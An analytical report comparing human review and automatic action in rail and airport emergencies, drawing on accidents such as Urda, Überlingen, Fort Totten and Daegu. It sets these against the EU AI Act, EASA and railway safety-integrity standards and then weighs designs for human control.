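When the Iryo's driver called at about 08:48, the control centre's dispatcher still had roughly four minutes to correct the order and stop the AVE. At 236 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.8 m/s² needs about 2.7 km to stop, so at 08:51 the AVE could have run on for another 78 seconds before it had to brake. El Español's *Los audios entre Adif y los maquinistas reflejan el caos* (2026) reports that nobody noticed after the driver's call that the AVE was heading for the stopped train.

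One train was stationary and another had permission to run at normal speed in the same section, but the people in the control centre did not connect these two facts. Software could have compared them and raised an alarm, and four minutes would have been enough for a person to check it. But the software would have needed reliable train positions, and the investigation has not yet established what information was available at Atocha during the failure.

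The driver of another Iryo train also received a wrong order to run normally, but did not follow it. González writes that this driver ignored the order and ran slowly, on sight. El Español's *La Agencia de Seguridad Ferroviaria alertó de fallos de comunicación* (2026) reports instead that the driver objected and the control centre agreed. The AVE's driver had the same doubt, but raised it with the person who had made the mistake, who confirmed the order.

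Letting the AVE move again was a release decision, so it was not urgent. The train was standing safely at 08:36, and waiting ten more minutes would only have made it late. But neither a colleague nor a machine checked the dispatcher's order against the position of the train in front.

A fixed speed limit would have made the wrong order far less dangerous, because at 40 km/h the AVE could have stopped in about 77 metres. On 8 November AITAT recommended restricted speed for high-speed trains in degraded operation. Renfe also set a limit of 40 km/h for LZB failures and told staff to confirm that the section ahead was empty, according to Crónica Central's *Adif niega haber rechazado las recomendaciones de seguridad de la CIAF* (2026). At that speed a train takes 15 minutes to cover 10 km, 12 minutes longer than at 200 km/h. This delay is acceptable if LZB fails occasionally, but daily failures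 would put staff under pressure to find exceptions.

### The warnings before Urda

Before AITAT replaced it, Spain's railway accident commission, CIAF, investigated a case in which a dispatcher wrongly let a train continue after equipment had stopped it. According to Corona Gómez (2026), in *La comisión de accidentes (CIAF) pidió en 2024 tomar medidas*, an AVE driver misread a signal at Cuenca on 25 June 2024 and passed it while it showed stop. The train protection system braked the train automatically, but neither the driver nor the dispatcher realised why, and the dispatcher authorised the train to continue.

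CIAF pointed out that the only safeguard left at Cuenca was a person checking that the track ahead was clear, and that this check was liable to fail. It recommended technical measures as well as better procedures. The weakness was in the human decision to release the train, so it matters little that the line used a different protection system from the one that failed at Urda.

In July 2026, after another incident, the commission told Adif, which runs Spain's main railway network, that protection against certain collisions depended "completely on the human factor" (Diario de Navarra, *La CIAF exigió sin éxito a Adif en julio que revisara los*, 2026). Qué!'s *Adif rechazó tres recomendaciones de seguridad ferroviaria* (2026) says that Adif rejected three of the five recommendations the commission made after Cuenca and did not revise its LZB procedures. Adif denies a general rejection, according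 to Crónica Central. On either account, the commission had identified the danger before the crash.

Workload may also have contributed. The failure affected six trains over about 63 kilometres, so the control centre had to handle several stopped trains at once. RTVE's *Los controladores de Atocha denuncian saturación en la red del AVE* (2026) reports that Atocha's dispatchers have complained of overload and too few staff. AITAT plans to examine how the work was organised. Neither the number of stopped trains nor the staffing problem explains by itself why the dispatcher chose LZB-4.

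In an earlier crash on the same line, LZB worked but did not prevent a collision. In January 2026, an Iryo train derailed at Adamuz and blocked the other track. The derailment triggered the emergency brakes of an oncoming Alvia train through LZB, but the trains collided 15 seconds after the first sign of trouble, according to the newspaper Ara. Braking at 0.8 m/s² for 15 seconds slows a train by only about 43 km/h. Human review would have used up that time, whereas a second check at Urda would have done no harm.

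### LaGuardia, 2026

At LaGuardia Airport in New York, automatic lights correctly showed red, but a fire engine drove onto the runway anyway. An Air Canada Express jet hit it while landing on the night of 22 March 2026. The two pilots died, and 39 other people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries, according to NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The agency's findings are still preliminary. AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* gives the times:

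| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:35:07 p.m. | The controller clears the jet to land |
| 11:37:04 | The controller clears "Truck 1 and company" to cross the runway, with the jet about 130 feet up and a quarter of a mile away |
| 11:37:12 | The controller tells the truck to stop |
| 11:37:20 | The controller tells it to stop again |
| About three seconds before impact | The red lights go out as the truck reaches the edge of the runway |

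The controller noticed the mistake within eight seconds, but at a typical landing speed of 130 knots the jet would have covered the quarter-mile in about six. The controller also had to radio the correction to a crew that had just received permission to go, and the truck kept accelerating after both calls. The NTSB is still investigating, and its preliminary findings do not establish why the crew kept driving.

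Press accounts differ on what the lights showed. According to the NTSB, they turned red as the jet approached and were still red while the emergency vehicles waited about 300 feet short of the line where they should have held. They went out when the truck was already at the runway's edge. The lights normally go out just before an aircraft passes, which saves time for a vehicle that is standing still but gives no protection against one that is already moving.

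The tower's warning system, ASDE-X, did not help either. It tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and should alert controllers when two are about to collide. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, and the system could not separate them all into individual targets, so it failed to match the fire engine's track with the jet's path and gave no alert. A controller used to hearing an alarm in such cases could easily take silence to mean that the runway was safe.

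Two controllers were on duty, as scheduled. One was handling an emergency on another aircraft, so the other was talking to traffic on both the runways and the taxiways. Adding a controller to share the work might have prevented the wrong clearance, but requiring a third person to approve each crossing would not have helped much, because the emergency vehicles needed permission quickly and the jet was seconds from landing.

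Brakes triggered by the red lights would have stopped the truck even if nobody heard a radio call. They would also stop fire engines on the way to a burning aircraft if the lights turned red by mistake. A fire service might accept this if the driver could override the brakes, but a driver with clearance from the tower might then have overridden them in this accident too. Transponders are an easier improvement because they would give the tower's existing software the information it lacked.

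### Überlingen and the rule on whom to obey

At both Urda and LaGuardia, people acted on spoken permission despite an automatic warning. Aviation has had a firm rule for one such conflict since shortly after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. A Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo jet with a crew of two had been approaching each other at 36,000 feet.

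Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units exchange data and choose opposite manoeuvres, so that one climbs and the other descends. The German accident investigator's report of 2004 reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
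| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions to either crew, so repeating the instruction to descend seemed sensible.

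The Zurich controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. The visual version of his conflict warning and the main telephone lines were switched off for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning on his own equipment and tried to call Zurich to warn him, but could not get through.

The investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A near miss in Japan in January 2001, which injured about 100 people, had already exposed the same problem. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must carry out a TCAS manoeuvre even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is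 over.

It makes sense for pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, when it conflicts with a controller, because it coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft and handles one narrow problem with current data. A controller's instruction might be better in a particular case, but if one crew follows the controller and the other follows TCAS, the result can be worse than if both had followed the same source. Later TCAS software can also reverse its advice if one aircraft moves the wrong way, so the system no longer relies entirely on both crews obeying it.

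Railways can use a simpler rule, because a train can usually stop and wait. If a person's instruction conflicts with a machine's over whether a train may move, the driver can follow the more cautious one. This rule would have kept the AVE at Urda to 40 km/h. Applied to airport ground vehicles, it would have kept the fire engine at the red lights. An aircraft in flight has no equally cautious option, so aviation needed a rule for which instruction pilots should follow.

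### Fort Totten, 2009

The cautious rule works only if at least one of the two sources detects the danger. During the evening rush hour on 22 June 2009, the Washington Metro's train control system failed to detect a train stopped near Fort Totten station, and nobody in the control centre knew of the failure. The system treated that section of track as empty and allowed the train behind to run at up to 55 mph (89 km/h).

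The second train was driving automatically. Its operator was officially there to monitor the automation, but in practice had no part in controlling the train until applying the emergency brake, too late to prevent the collision. Nine people died, including the operator. If the brakes slowed the train at 1.3 m/s², it needed about 230 metres to stop from 55 mph, so an operator who first saw the stopped train from any closer could not have avoided hitting it.

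The fault in this track circuit let trains through, whereas a broken wire would have stopped them. The NTSB's 2010 report found that a stray signal had passed from the circuit's transmitter to its receiver through the surrounding equipment instead of the rails. The train's wheels could not short-circuit this signal, so the receiver registered the track as clear even with a train on it.

The circuit had been failing to detect trains since technicians replaced a component five days earlier. An undetected train received a command to stop, but most trains were moving fast enough to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. The train that was struck had been running more slowly under manual control and stopped entirely within the faulty section.

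The control centre received so many alarms about irregular track circuits that they were of little use as a warning. People had caught the same problem in 2005, when train operators near Rosslyn station braked by hand to avoid hitting trains that the system had failed to detect. Metro's engineers then developed a better test for track circuits, but the Metro did not use it across the network. The NTSB named this failure as part of the probable cause.

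Soon after the crash, the NTSB urged the Metro to monitor track data continuously for trains that disappear. A train that was in one section must still be there or have entered a neighbouring one. If the data show it in neither, the software should raise an alarm and prompt staff to stop or slow the trains nearby. This check needs no new sensors, and it would probably have flagged the faulty circuit during the five days before the crash. However, ordinary detection faults would also trigger it, so the railway would have to repair circuits quickly enough that staff still trusted the alarms.

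After the crash, the Metro had operators drive all trains by hand, but they still depended on the same track circuits for their speed limits. Manual driving was a reasonable precaution while engineers tested the circuits, but it was a poor substitute for repairing them.

### Two metro fires: Baku and Daegu

Stopping a train can prevent a collision, but two metro fires show that it can be unsafe when the train is on fire. On 28 October 1995, a train in Baku, Azerbaijan, caught fire after an electrical fault. It had just left Ulduz station and stopped about 200 metres into the tunnel. The driver reported the fire and asked for the power to be cut so that passengers could get out.

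Smoke filled the tunnel, and passengers struggled to open some of the doors. About a quarter of an hour later, staff changed the direction of the ventilation, which drew smoke towards many of the people escaping. The official death toll was 289, including three rescuers. Most of the victims died from the smoke.

If the train could still move, it should probably have continued to the next station, where passengers could have left through the doors onto a platform. The fault that started the fire may also have disabled the train, but once the power was off, nobody could try to move it. A program that braked every train on detecting smoke would stop even those that could still move.

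At about 9:53 a.m. on 18 February 2003, a man set fire to flammable liquid on a train at Jungangno station in Daegu, South Korea. Around three minutes later, a second train pulled in on the opposite track. The control centre knew about the fire but had only told the second train's driver to proceed with caution.

The second train then lost power and could not leave. Accounts of the disaster attribute this to an automatic shutdown after the fire started. The driver at first told passengers to wait while he asked the control centre for instructions. When he fled, he took the train's master key with him, which left many of the doors closed. The fire killed 192 people, most of them on the second train.

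| | Baku | Daegu |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fire started | On the train | On another train in the station ahead |
| What the train did | Stopped in the tunnel | Continued into the station |
| Probably the better choice | Continue to the next station, if it could move | Wait at the previous station |
| Time to choose | Very little after the fault | About three minutes |
| Who was most at risk | Passengers on the burning train | Passengers on the second train |

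At Daegu, three minutes was enough time to hold the second train. An automatic hold on all trains that had not yet left the neighbouring stations would have been a low-risk protective stop, because passengers could have waited at a platform. Equipment detected the fire early, but staff reportedly took the alarm for another false one. Automatic holding would have removed that human decision, but it would also have delayed trains for each false alarm.

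Software should hold a train only if it has the train's position relative to the fire. A train at the previous platform should stay there. If a train is already in the tunnel behind a burning station, the best option may be to reverse or to run through the station without stopping, depending on the smoke and whether the track is clear. A burning train should usually continue to a place where people can get off. A sensor that reports only "smoke" does not distinguish between these cases.

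Cutting the power supply can protect passengers who walk along the track, but at Daegu it trapped a train beside a fire. A system that cuts the power automatically should first allow trains to clear the station, unless electrocution or an electrical fire is the more immediate danger. No fixed rule will be right for every fire, because people on the track may need the power off while people on a train need it on.

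### Runaways diverted on purpose

When a runaway train has no working brakes, a dispatcher can only choose where it goes. On 20 June 2003, 31 freight cars without a locomotive rolled out of a yard at Montclair, California, and ran about 28 miles (45 km) towards Los Angeles. Union Pacific, which owned the line, diverted them onto a side track in the city of Commerce, where it expected them to derail.

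The railway had about half an hour, which was enough time to consider where to send the cars. If the cars had continued, they could have reached busier tracks and yards closer to the centre of Los Angeles, and might have hit another train. Most of them derailed in Commerce, and lumber and wreckage crashed into houses beside the line, where residents had received no warning. About a dozen people had minor injuries.

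The diversion may have prevented something worse, but it endangered people who had been safe until then, and nobody asked or told them. An interlocking could accept the route, and software that counted only the danger to trains and passengers would have rated a side track in a residential area as a good option.

On 5 November 2018, an iron ore train with four locomotives and 268 wagons ran away in Western Australia, injuring no one. The mining company BHP was running it towards Port Hedland when a lost connection in its electronic brake system triggered the emergency brakes. The driver climbed down to secure the wagons, and the train then rolled away without him.

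The runaway train travelled about 90 km in about 50 minutes and reached around 160 km/h. Staff at BHP's control centre in Perth, more than 1,000 km away, set the points at Turner to derail it. The derailment destroyed much of the train and a stretch of track, but kept the train away from Port Hedland and from anyone working further down the line. Turner was remote, so the diversion put almost nobody at new risk.

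| | Commerce, 2003 | Turner, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Roughly half an hour | About 50 minutes |
| Who decided | Union Pacific staff | BHP control centre staff in Perth |
| People at risk if the train continued | People on and near busier tracks towards Los Angeles | Workers along the line and people near the port |
| People at risk from the diversion | Residents beside the side track | Almost nobody |

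Neither case supports diverting a runaway without human review, because both left people time to decide. Software could have helped by listing the places where the train might derail, with the number of people near each and the minutes left before it reached the points. At Commerce, the most useful automatic action might have been to warn the people beside the chosen track, since half an hour was enough to get many of them away from their houses.

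The Australian runaway began when the train's brakes released automatically as a side effect of saving battery power. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the electronic brakes shut down, as designed, an hour after the emergency stop. The driver had not applied the separate air brake, which the procedure required, and staff had not yet secured enough wagons by hand. The automatic stop had worked, but a battery timer released the brakes without checking whether anything else was holding the train. The stop should have lasted until someone confirmed that the train was secure, or the brakes should have stayed on when the batteries ran out.

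### Emergencies that nobody investigates

Investigators choose cases that ended badly or nearly did. If a dispatcher dictates the wrong order and the driver objects, they may just correct the form. The objection from the other Iryo driver became known only because 69 people died on the same line that morning. When automatic equipment stops a train in time, the records may show only a delay of a few minutes.

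Accident reports cannot show whether people or machines make better decisions, because they don't record how many decisions each made. Suppose a railway investigates ten accidents and finds that a person made the fatal decision in eight and software in two. People look four times as dangerous. But if people had made 9,500 of the railway's emergency decisions and software 500, then people failed once in about 1,190 decisions and software once in 250. If the shares were reversed, the same ten accidents would make software look far safer.

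Hindsight is a second problem. After a collision, the 000 on the AVE's display and the missing train at Fort Totten look like obvious warnings, but staff saw such signals among many others, most of which turned out to be harmless. An investigator can show that a warning was there and how much time remained. It is harder to judge how many other trains the railway would have stopped if staff had acted on every similar warning.

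Near misses are useful evidence because they include mistakes that a person or a system caught. The incidents at Cuenca and Rosslyn each revealed a weakness years before a fatal crash. Reported near misses are still a biased sample, because a person has to recognise and report each one. At Cuenca, staff did not realise at first that the train had passed a signal at stop.

Routine records could provide the missing comparison. AITAT collected the log of telephone orders from Atocha to reconstruct one morning. Checking a random sample of such orders from ordinary LZB failures against the trains' positions would show how often dispatchers choose the wrong form, how often drivers catch the error, and how many correct orders an automatic check would have blocked.

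## What laws and standards require

A railway can reject an accident investigator's recommendation, as Adif reportedly did after Cuenca, but it has to obey the law. Some rules on automation require a person to review an action before it happens. Others require only that a person can intervene while the system runs, or that somebody is responsible for the result. In the landslide example, where the train had to start braking within 19 seconds, a strict requirement for prior review could cause the collision.

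### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 deals with human oversight of these systems. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
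- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements all concern the ability to intervene. Article 14 requires approval before action only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required prior review for high-risk AI in general, but chose not to.

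Under the two-person rule, if Munich airport had used face recognition to look for the woman who walked through security unchecked, two people would have had to confirm a match before staff acted on it. EU or national law can waive the rule for police and border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Software that brakes a train within a second could probably comply with Article 14, though this is less clear because nobody can prevent the brake command. The article applies its requirements "as appropriate and proportionate" and mentions reversing an output as well as overriding it. A dispatcher can reverse the braking by letting the train go again. This argument is weaker for an automatic evacuation, because staff cannot quickly bring a crowd back.

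Article 14 sets no minimum time for intervening. A three-second veto window would formally give the dispatcher the power to override, and a regulator who objected would have to rely on the word "effectively". The stop button also needs more thought for rerouting than for most software. In the earlier example of three trains on a single-track line, switching off the program after it had let train B into the station would have left all three trains stuck, so a safe state for the software has to include a safe place for each train.

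### How far the Act reaches

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk in two main ways, one of which is through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. The infrastructure on that list, as the Austrian regulator RTR summarises it, is critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it does not include railways or airports.

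The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists, among its draft examples of high-risk AI, systems that control the fire alarms of a cloud computing centre and systems that adjust traffic lights. Oddly, the same fire alarm software would not be high-risk under this category in an underground station or an airport terminal, where far more people would depend on it.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category "a narrow gateway" because the AI must also be a safety component. The Commission's draft is inconsistent about tools that only inform an operator. It counts software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid as high-risk if the software supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns, but excludes software that detects anomalies in the same kind of data for an operator to check. A smoke detection tool for dispatchers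 would raise the same difficulty if the EU added railways to the list.

The other way AI can be classed as high-risk is through product law. This applies when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an independent body. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* counts triggering a safe stop as a safety function, and gives the example of AI on a train meant to prevent collisions.

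However, most of the Act does not apply directly to rail and civil aviation, which are in Section B of its product list. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Under these amendments, Article 14 does not apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products. The provisions that do are mainly the classification rule, a provision on testing, and the articles that amend each sector's laws.

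The Act's high-risk requirements can still reach railways indirectly. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under the EU's rail directive, according to its *Article 106*. The 2026 amendments added the same duty for new rules on aerodromes and their safety equipment. "Take into account" is a fairly weak phrase, so the Commission could require that a dispatcher be able to cancel an automatic reroute, or it could conclude that existing rail safety law is enough. The amendments are stricter on machinery. The Commission must ensure that new machinery rules reflect the relevant requirements, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

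Some of the most dangerous places may fall outside both routes. The rail directive does not cover metros, and the aviation rules on aerodromes mainly concern the safe operation of aircraft. AI that stops metro trains during a tunnel fire or evacuates a check-in hall may therefore be subject only to national law, fire codes and technical standards.

The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a safety function depends on the purpose the provider intends, and making a service more efficient does not count. But AI whose failure would endanger people is a safety component whatever its stated purpose, so a supplier could not avoid the classification merely by describing a rerouting program as a tool for punctuality. If the program can send a train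 into smoke, its failure could endanger people even when the interlocking prevents collisions.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The start date for the uses in Annex III has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products is now 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

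Until then, EU countries may allow real-world trials of AI in rail and aviation products, under a plan agreed with the relevant authority. The trials are meant to check whether the AI meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14, so a trial could measure whether dispatchers manage to use a veto in time.

### Europe's levels of aviation AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it divides work with people. The first two columns below follow the scale EASA presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization. The third compares that scale with the terms for human control used so far.

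| EASA level | What the AI does | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision | No decision to control |
| 1: assistance | Helps a person to gather information or decide | In the loop |
| 2: teaming | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | On the loop |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Often out of the loop |

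A program that recommends closing a terminal would be at Level 1. If it closed the doors itself while an operator watched, it would be at Level 2. This scale, like the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, does not include the time available to intervene.

In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and gives guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics, in line with the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. The second proposal would matter more to airports because it would add the guidance to rules they already have to follow.

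Guidance for Level 3 is at an earlier stage. EASA (2026) published a draft of its AI concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft explores operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, the method behind some of the train planners tested in Germany and Switzerland.

EASA's levels describe a system but do not by themselves permit or forbid it. Level 2 requires human oversight by definition, but at Level 3 there may be no such oversight, only an organisation responsible for the outcome. EASA has therefore not adopted the principle that a person must review every action.

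### Integrity levels on the railway

Railway standards for automatic equipment limit how often it may fail dangerously. Under EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling systems, engineers first identify a hazard, such as a signal that clears when a train is in the section ahead. They then set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failure for the function, which determines the safety integrity level (SIL).

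| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Interlockings and automatic train protection on main lines usually have to meet safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4), the highest level. The standard makes the developer responsible for producing a safety case, a documented argument that the equipment is safe enough, and independent assessors responsible for checking it. It does not require a person to approve each brake command.

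A needless stop normally does not count as a dangerous failure. Designers can therefore make equipment safer by making nearly every fault stop the trains, as a broken wire in a track circuit does. This is one reason automatic stops became common so early. Rerouting has no such default, because if a program fails halfway through a plan, sending a train to another platform is not always safe.

Testing alone cannot prove such low failure rates. If a system has r dangerous failures per hour on average, the chance that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million hours, a railway would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take about 34,000 years with one installation, or 34 years with a thousand installations.

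For software, the standards therefore rely mostly on how developers specify, write and check it, with stricter methods at higher levels. This suits an interlocking, which has a table of rules, but a learned planner has no such table, and retraining can change its behaviour so that earlier evidence no longer applies. Even 300 million hours in a simulator would test the planner only on the fires that somebody had thought to include.

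An hourly failure rate can also make a rarely used planner look safer than it is. Suppose a railway needs an emergency reroute once every ten years, and the planner chooses a harmful route one time in ten. That averages one harmful route per century, or about one every 880,000 hours, which would fall within SIL 1. Passengers in each emergency would still face a one-in-ten chance of being sent on a harmful route.

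IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sets limits on how often a function may fail when needed, for functions needed no more than once a year. The function must fail less than one time in ten at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and less than one time in 10,000 at SIL 4. To demonstrate the SIL 4 rate by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, the planner would have to handle about 30,000 realistic emergencies without choosing a harmful route.

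If the planner sends its route requests to a certified interlocking, the developer does not have to prove that the planner will never request a conflicting route, because the interlocking would reject it. A railway can therefore run a pilot such as Germany's ADA-PMB without certifying the planner to SIL 4.

But the interlocking does not keep trains away from a fire. If the railway relies on the planner to do that, the planner is performing a safety function, which needs its own evidence. A developer who relies on the dispatcher to catch bad routes would have to show how often dispatchers catch them. The experiments in which pilots approved faulty automated actions suggest that nobody should assume the rate is high.

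### Fires on unattended metros

Driverless metros have already had to settle some of these questions, because there may be no staff on the train to smell smoke or open a door. The international standard IEC 62267 sets out the safety requirements that make up for the missing driver. It uses grades of automation, and trains at grade 4 run with no staff on board.

In the lower grades, people are responsible for detecting fire, smoke or a derailment and for handling an evacuation. In grade 4, the technical system, control centre staff, or both may be responsible. The standard therefore requires neither human review nor an automatic response. Each metro has to analyse the hazards on its own line and show that its choice is acceptable.

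The fires at Baku and Daegu give metros good reason to treat a burning train differently from the trains behind it. An onboard smoke alarm should not automatically trigger an emergency stop between stations, but it could hold any trains following behind.

Evacuation into a tunnel is harder to automate. Passengers may force a door and climb down, so the metro has to keep other trains away and may have to cut the power to the track. The control centre also needs cameras and a voice link to tell people which way to walk. A fixed rule can stop approaching trains as soon as a door opens, but choosing the direction of escape requires knowing where the smoke is, which the door sensor does not detect.

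NFPA 130, the American fire standard for transit and passenger railways, requires exits, including stairs and passages, large enough to clear a station platform within four minutes and bring everyone to a point of safety within six. These limits do not specify whether a person or a program should order the evacuation, and they exclude the time taken to decide.

### American guidance and a failed bill

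The closest American guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with Australia's cyber security agency and partners from the United States and five other countries. It covers AI connected to equipment that controls physical processes, such as those in dams, power stations and traffic systems. Operators are not legally required to follow it.

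The guidance tells operators to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop. It mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, though operators may also apply it to older automation. Of the rules covered so far, it comes closest to a general preference for human review before action. But it does not prohibit active control without a human in the loop, and it acknowledges that AI may help keep equipment in a known safe state.

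One reason it gives for keeping a person in the loop is "latency limitations", which is hard to apply to emergencies. AI can be too slow for some control tasks, but a human reviewer usually adds much more delay. For an earthquake or a train running towards a landslide, a simple automatic stop avoids both delays.

CISA's advice on network design may restrict automatic rerouting more than its wording on human control does. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back in. A planner connected this way could show a dispatcher the best route but could not request it from the interlocking. This protects the railway from an attacker who takes over the planner, but a person, or a separate and tightly restricted channel, has to pass on every route.

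Other parts of the guidance apply whichever form of control a railway chooses. Operators should:

- find out how many false alarms to expect for each real one
- set thresholds at which the system falls back to conventional automation or manual control
- record the AI's decisions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them from a person's.

The guidance concludes that "humans are responsible for functional safety". That is sensible, but it would not help a dispatcher who is held responsible for a decision they had no time to change.

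California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. According to his office, the bill would have required people to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time, and to review and approve any plan or action the AI proposed before it was carried out. Transportation was among the sectors the bill named.

The bill passed the state Senate 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). It applied only to state agencies, so it probably would not have covered BART, which is a regional district, or Los Angeles's main airport, which the city owns. It could have applied to the state's high-speed rail authority.

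California's SB 833 defined AI broadly enough to include any automated decision system that an agency used to operate, manage or control access to critical infrastructure (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *SB 833*, 2025). Taken literally, that might include a server that slows trains after an earthquake warning, or a door that closes when someone walks the wrong way. Requiring approval for these would remove most of their benefit. The summary in BillTrack50's *CA SB833* (2025) mentions some exceptions to prior approval, and for emergency equipment those exceptions would have mattered more than the main rule.

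SB 833 did not become law. It stalled in the Assembly in 2025 and, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), was held in committee again on 13 August 2026, shortly before the two-year session ended. McNerney had meanwhile introduced SB 1011, a narrower bill that left out transport. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes it as requiring human oversight of AI in electricity and gas networks.

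### China's plan for AI safety assessment

In October 2026, China's National Railway Administration published a railway technology plan for the country's current five-year planning period. An reports that the regulator wants to build a national system for testing the safety of AI on railways and assessing its risks.

The same plan calls for AI models built for railways that can predict accurately and make "intelligent decisions", and for continuous safety assessment of moving trains. The regulator therefore intends to promote these systems as well as test them. The testers could get good access to operating data as a result, but they could also face pressure to approve systems the plan is meant to encourage.

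The published outline does not require human review before action, the ability to intervene, or a named responsible person. Those rules could follow once the testing system exists. It will matter whether that system tests automatic stops separately from rerouting, since a general national certificate for "railway AI" would give little information about where a program would send a train during a fire.

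## Proposed designs for human control

Laws and standards leave much of the choice to the railway or airport operator, which must decide in advance which actions the software may take, who may cancel them, and what happens if nobody answers an alarm. Most proposals use one or more of six designs.

### One smoke alarm, six designs

Suppose a detector reports smoke at an underground station beneath an airport terminal. The next train is 2,250 metres away and travelling at 90 km/h, so it will reach the platform in 90 seconds. Braking at 1 m/s² takes 25 seconds, so the railway sets the deadline for a stop command at 65 seconds after the alarm. A command at 77 seconds could still stop the train just at the edge of the platform, so the earlier deadline leaves a margin of about 300 metres.

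The dispatcher needs 20 seconds to read the alarm and 40 seconds to check a camera, which leaves 5 seconds before the deadline. If review times vary as assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 10 seconds), about three in ten reviews will miss the deadline.

The last column below assumes that another incident occupies the dispatcher for two minutes, so the review ends 180 seconds after the alarm. The delays assume that the train sets off again as soon as the review ends and accelerates as quickly as it braked.

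| Design | If the alarm is real | If it is false | If the dispatcher is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve before action | The train brakes at 60 seconds and stops about 440 metres away | No delay | The train enters the smoky station at 90 seconds |
| Act unless vetoed | The train brakes by 65 seconds | No delay if the dispatcher cancels in time | The train brakes at 65 seconds; a false alarm delays it by about 2 minutes |
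| Act at once, with release by a person | The train brakes immediately and stops about 1.9 km away | About 1 minute's delay | The train waits; a false alarm delays it by about 3 minutes |
| Choose among plans approved in advance | The dispatcher starts a plan between 60 and 65 seconds | No delay | Nothing happens unless one plan is the default |
| Automate stopping but not rerouting | The train brakes immediately, and the dispatcher then chooses its route | About 1 minute's delay | The train waits about 3 minutes for a decision |
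| Slow the train first | The train slows to 30 km/h, and the dispatcher can still stop it after the review | About 40 seconds' delay | The review still ends in time; a false alarm delays the train by about 2 minutes |

Slowing the train works well here because it gives the dispatcher more time. At 30 km/h the train would arrive about 253 seconds after the alarm, and it needs only 8 seconds to stop. The dispatcher therefore has about 245 seconds to act, nearly four times as long as before.

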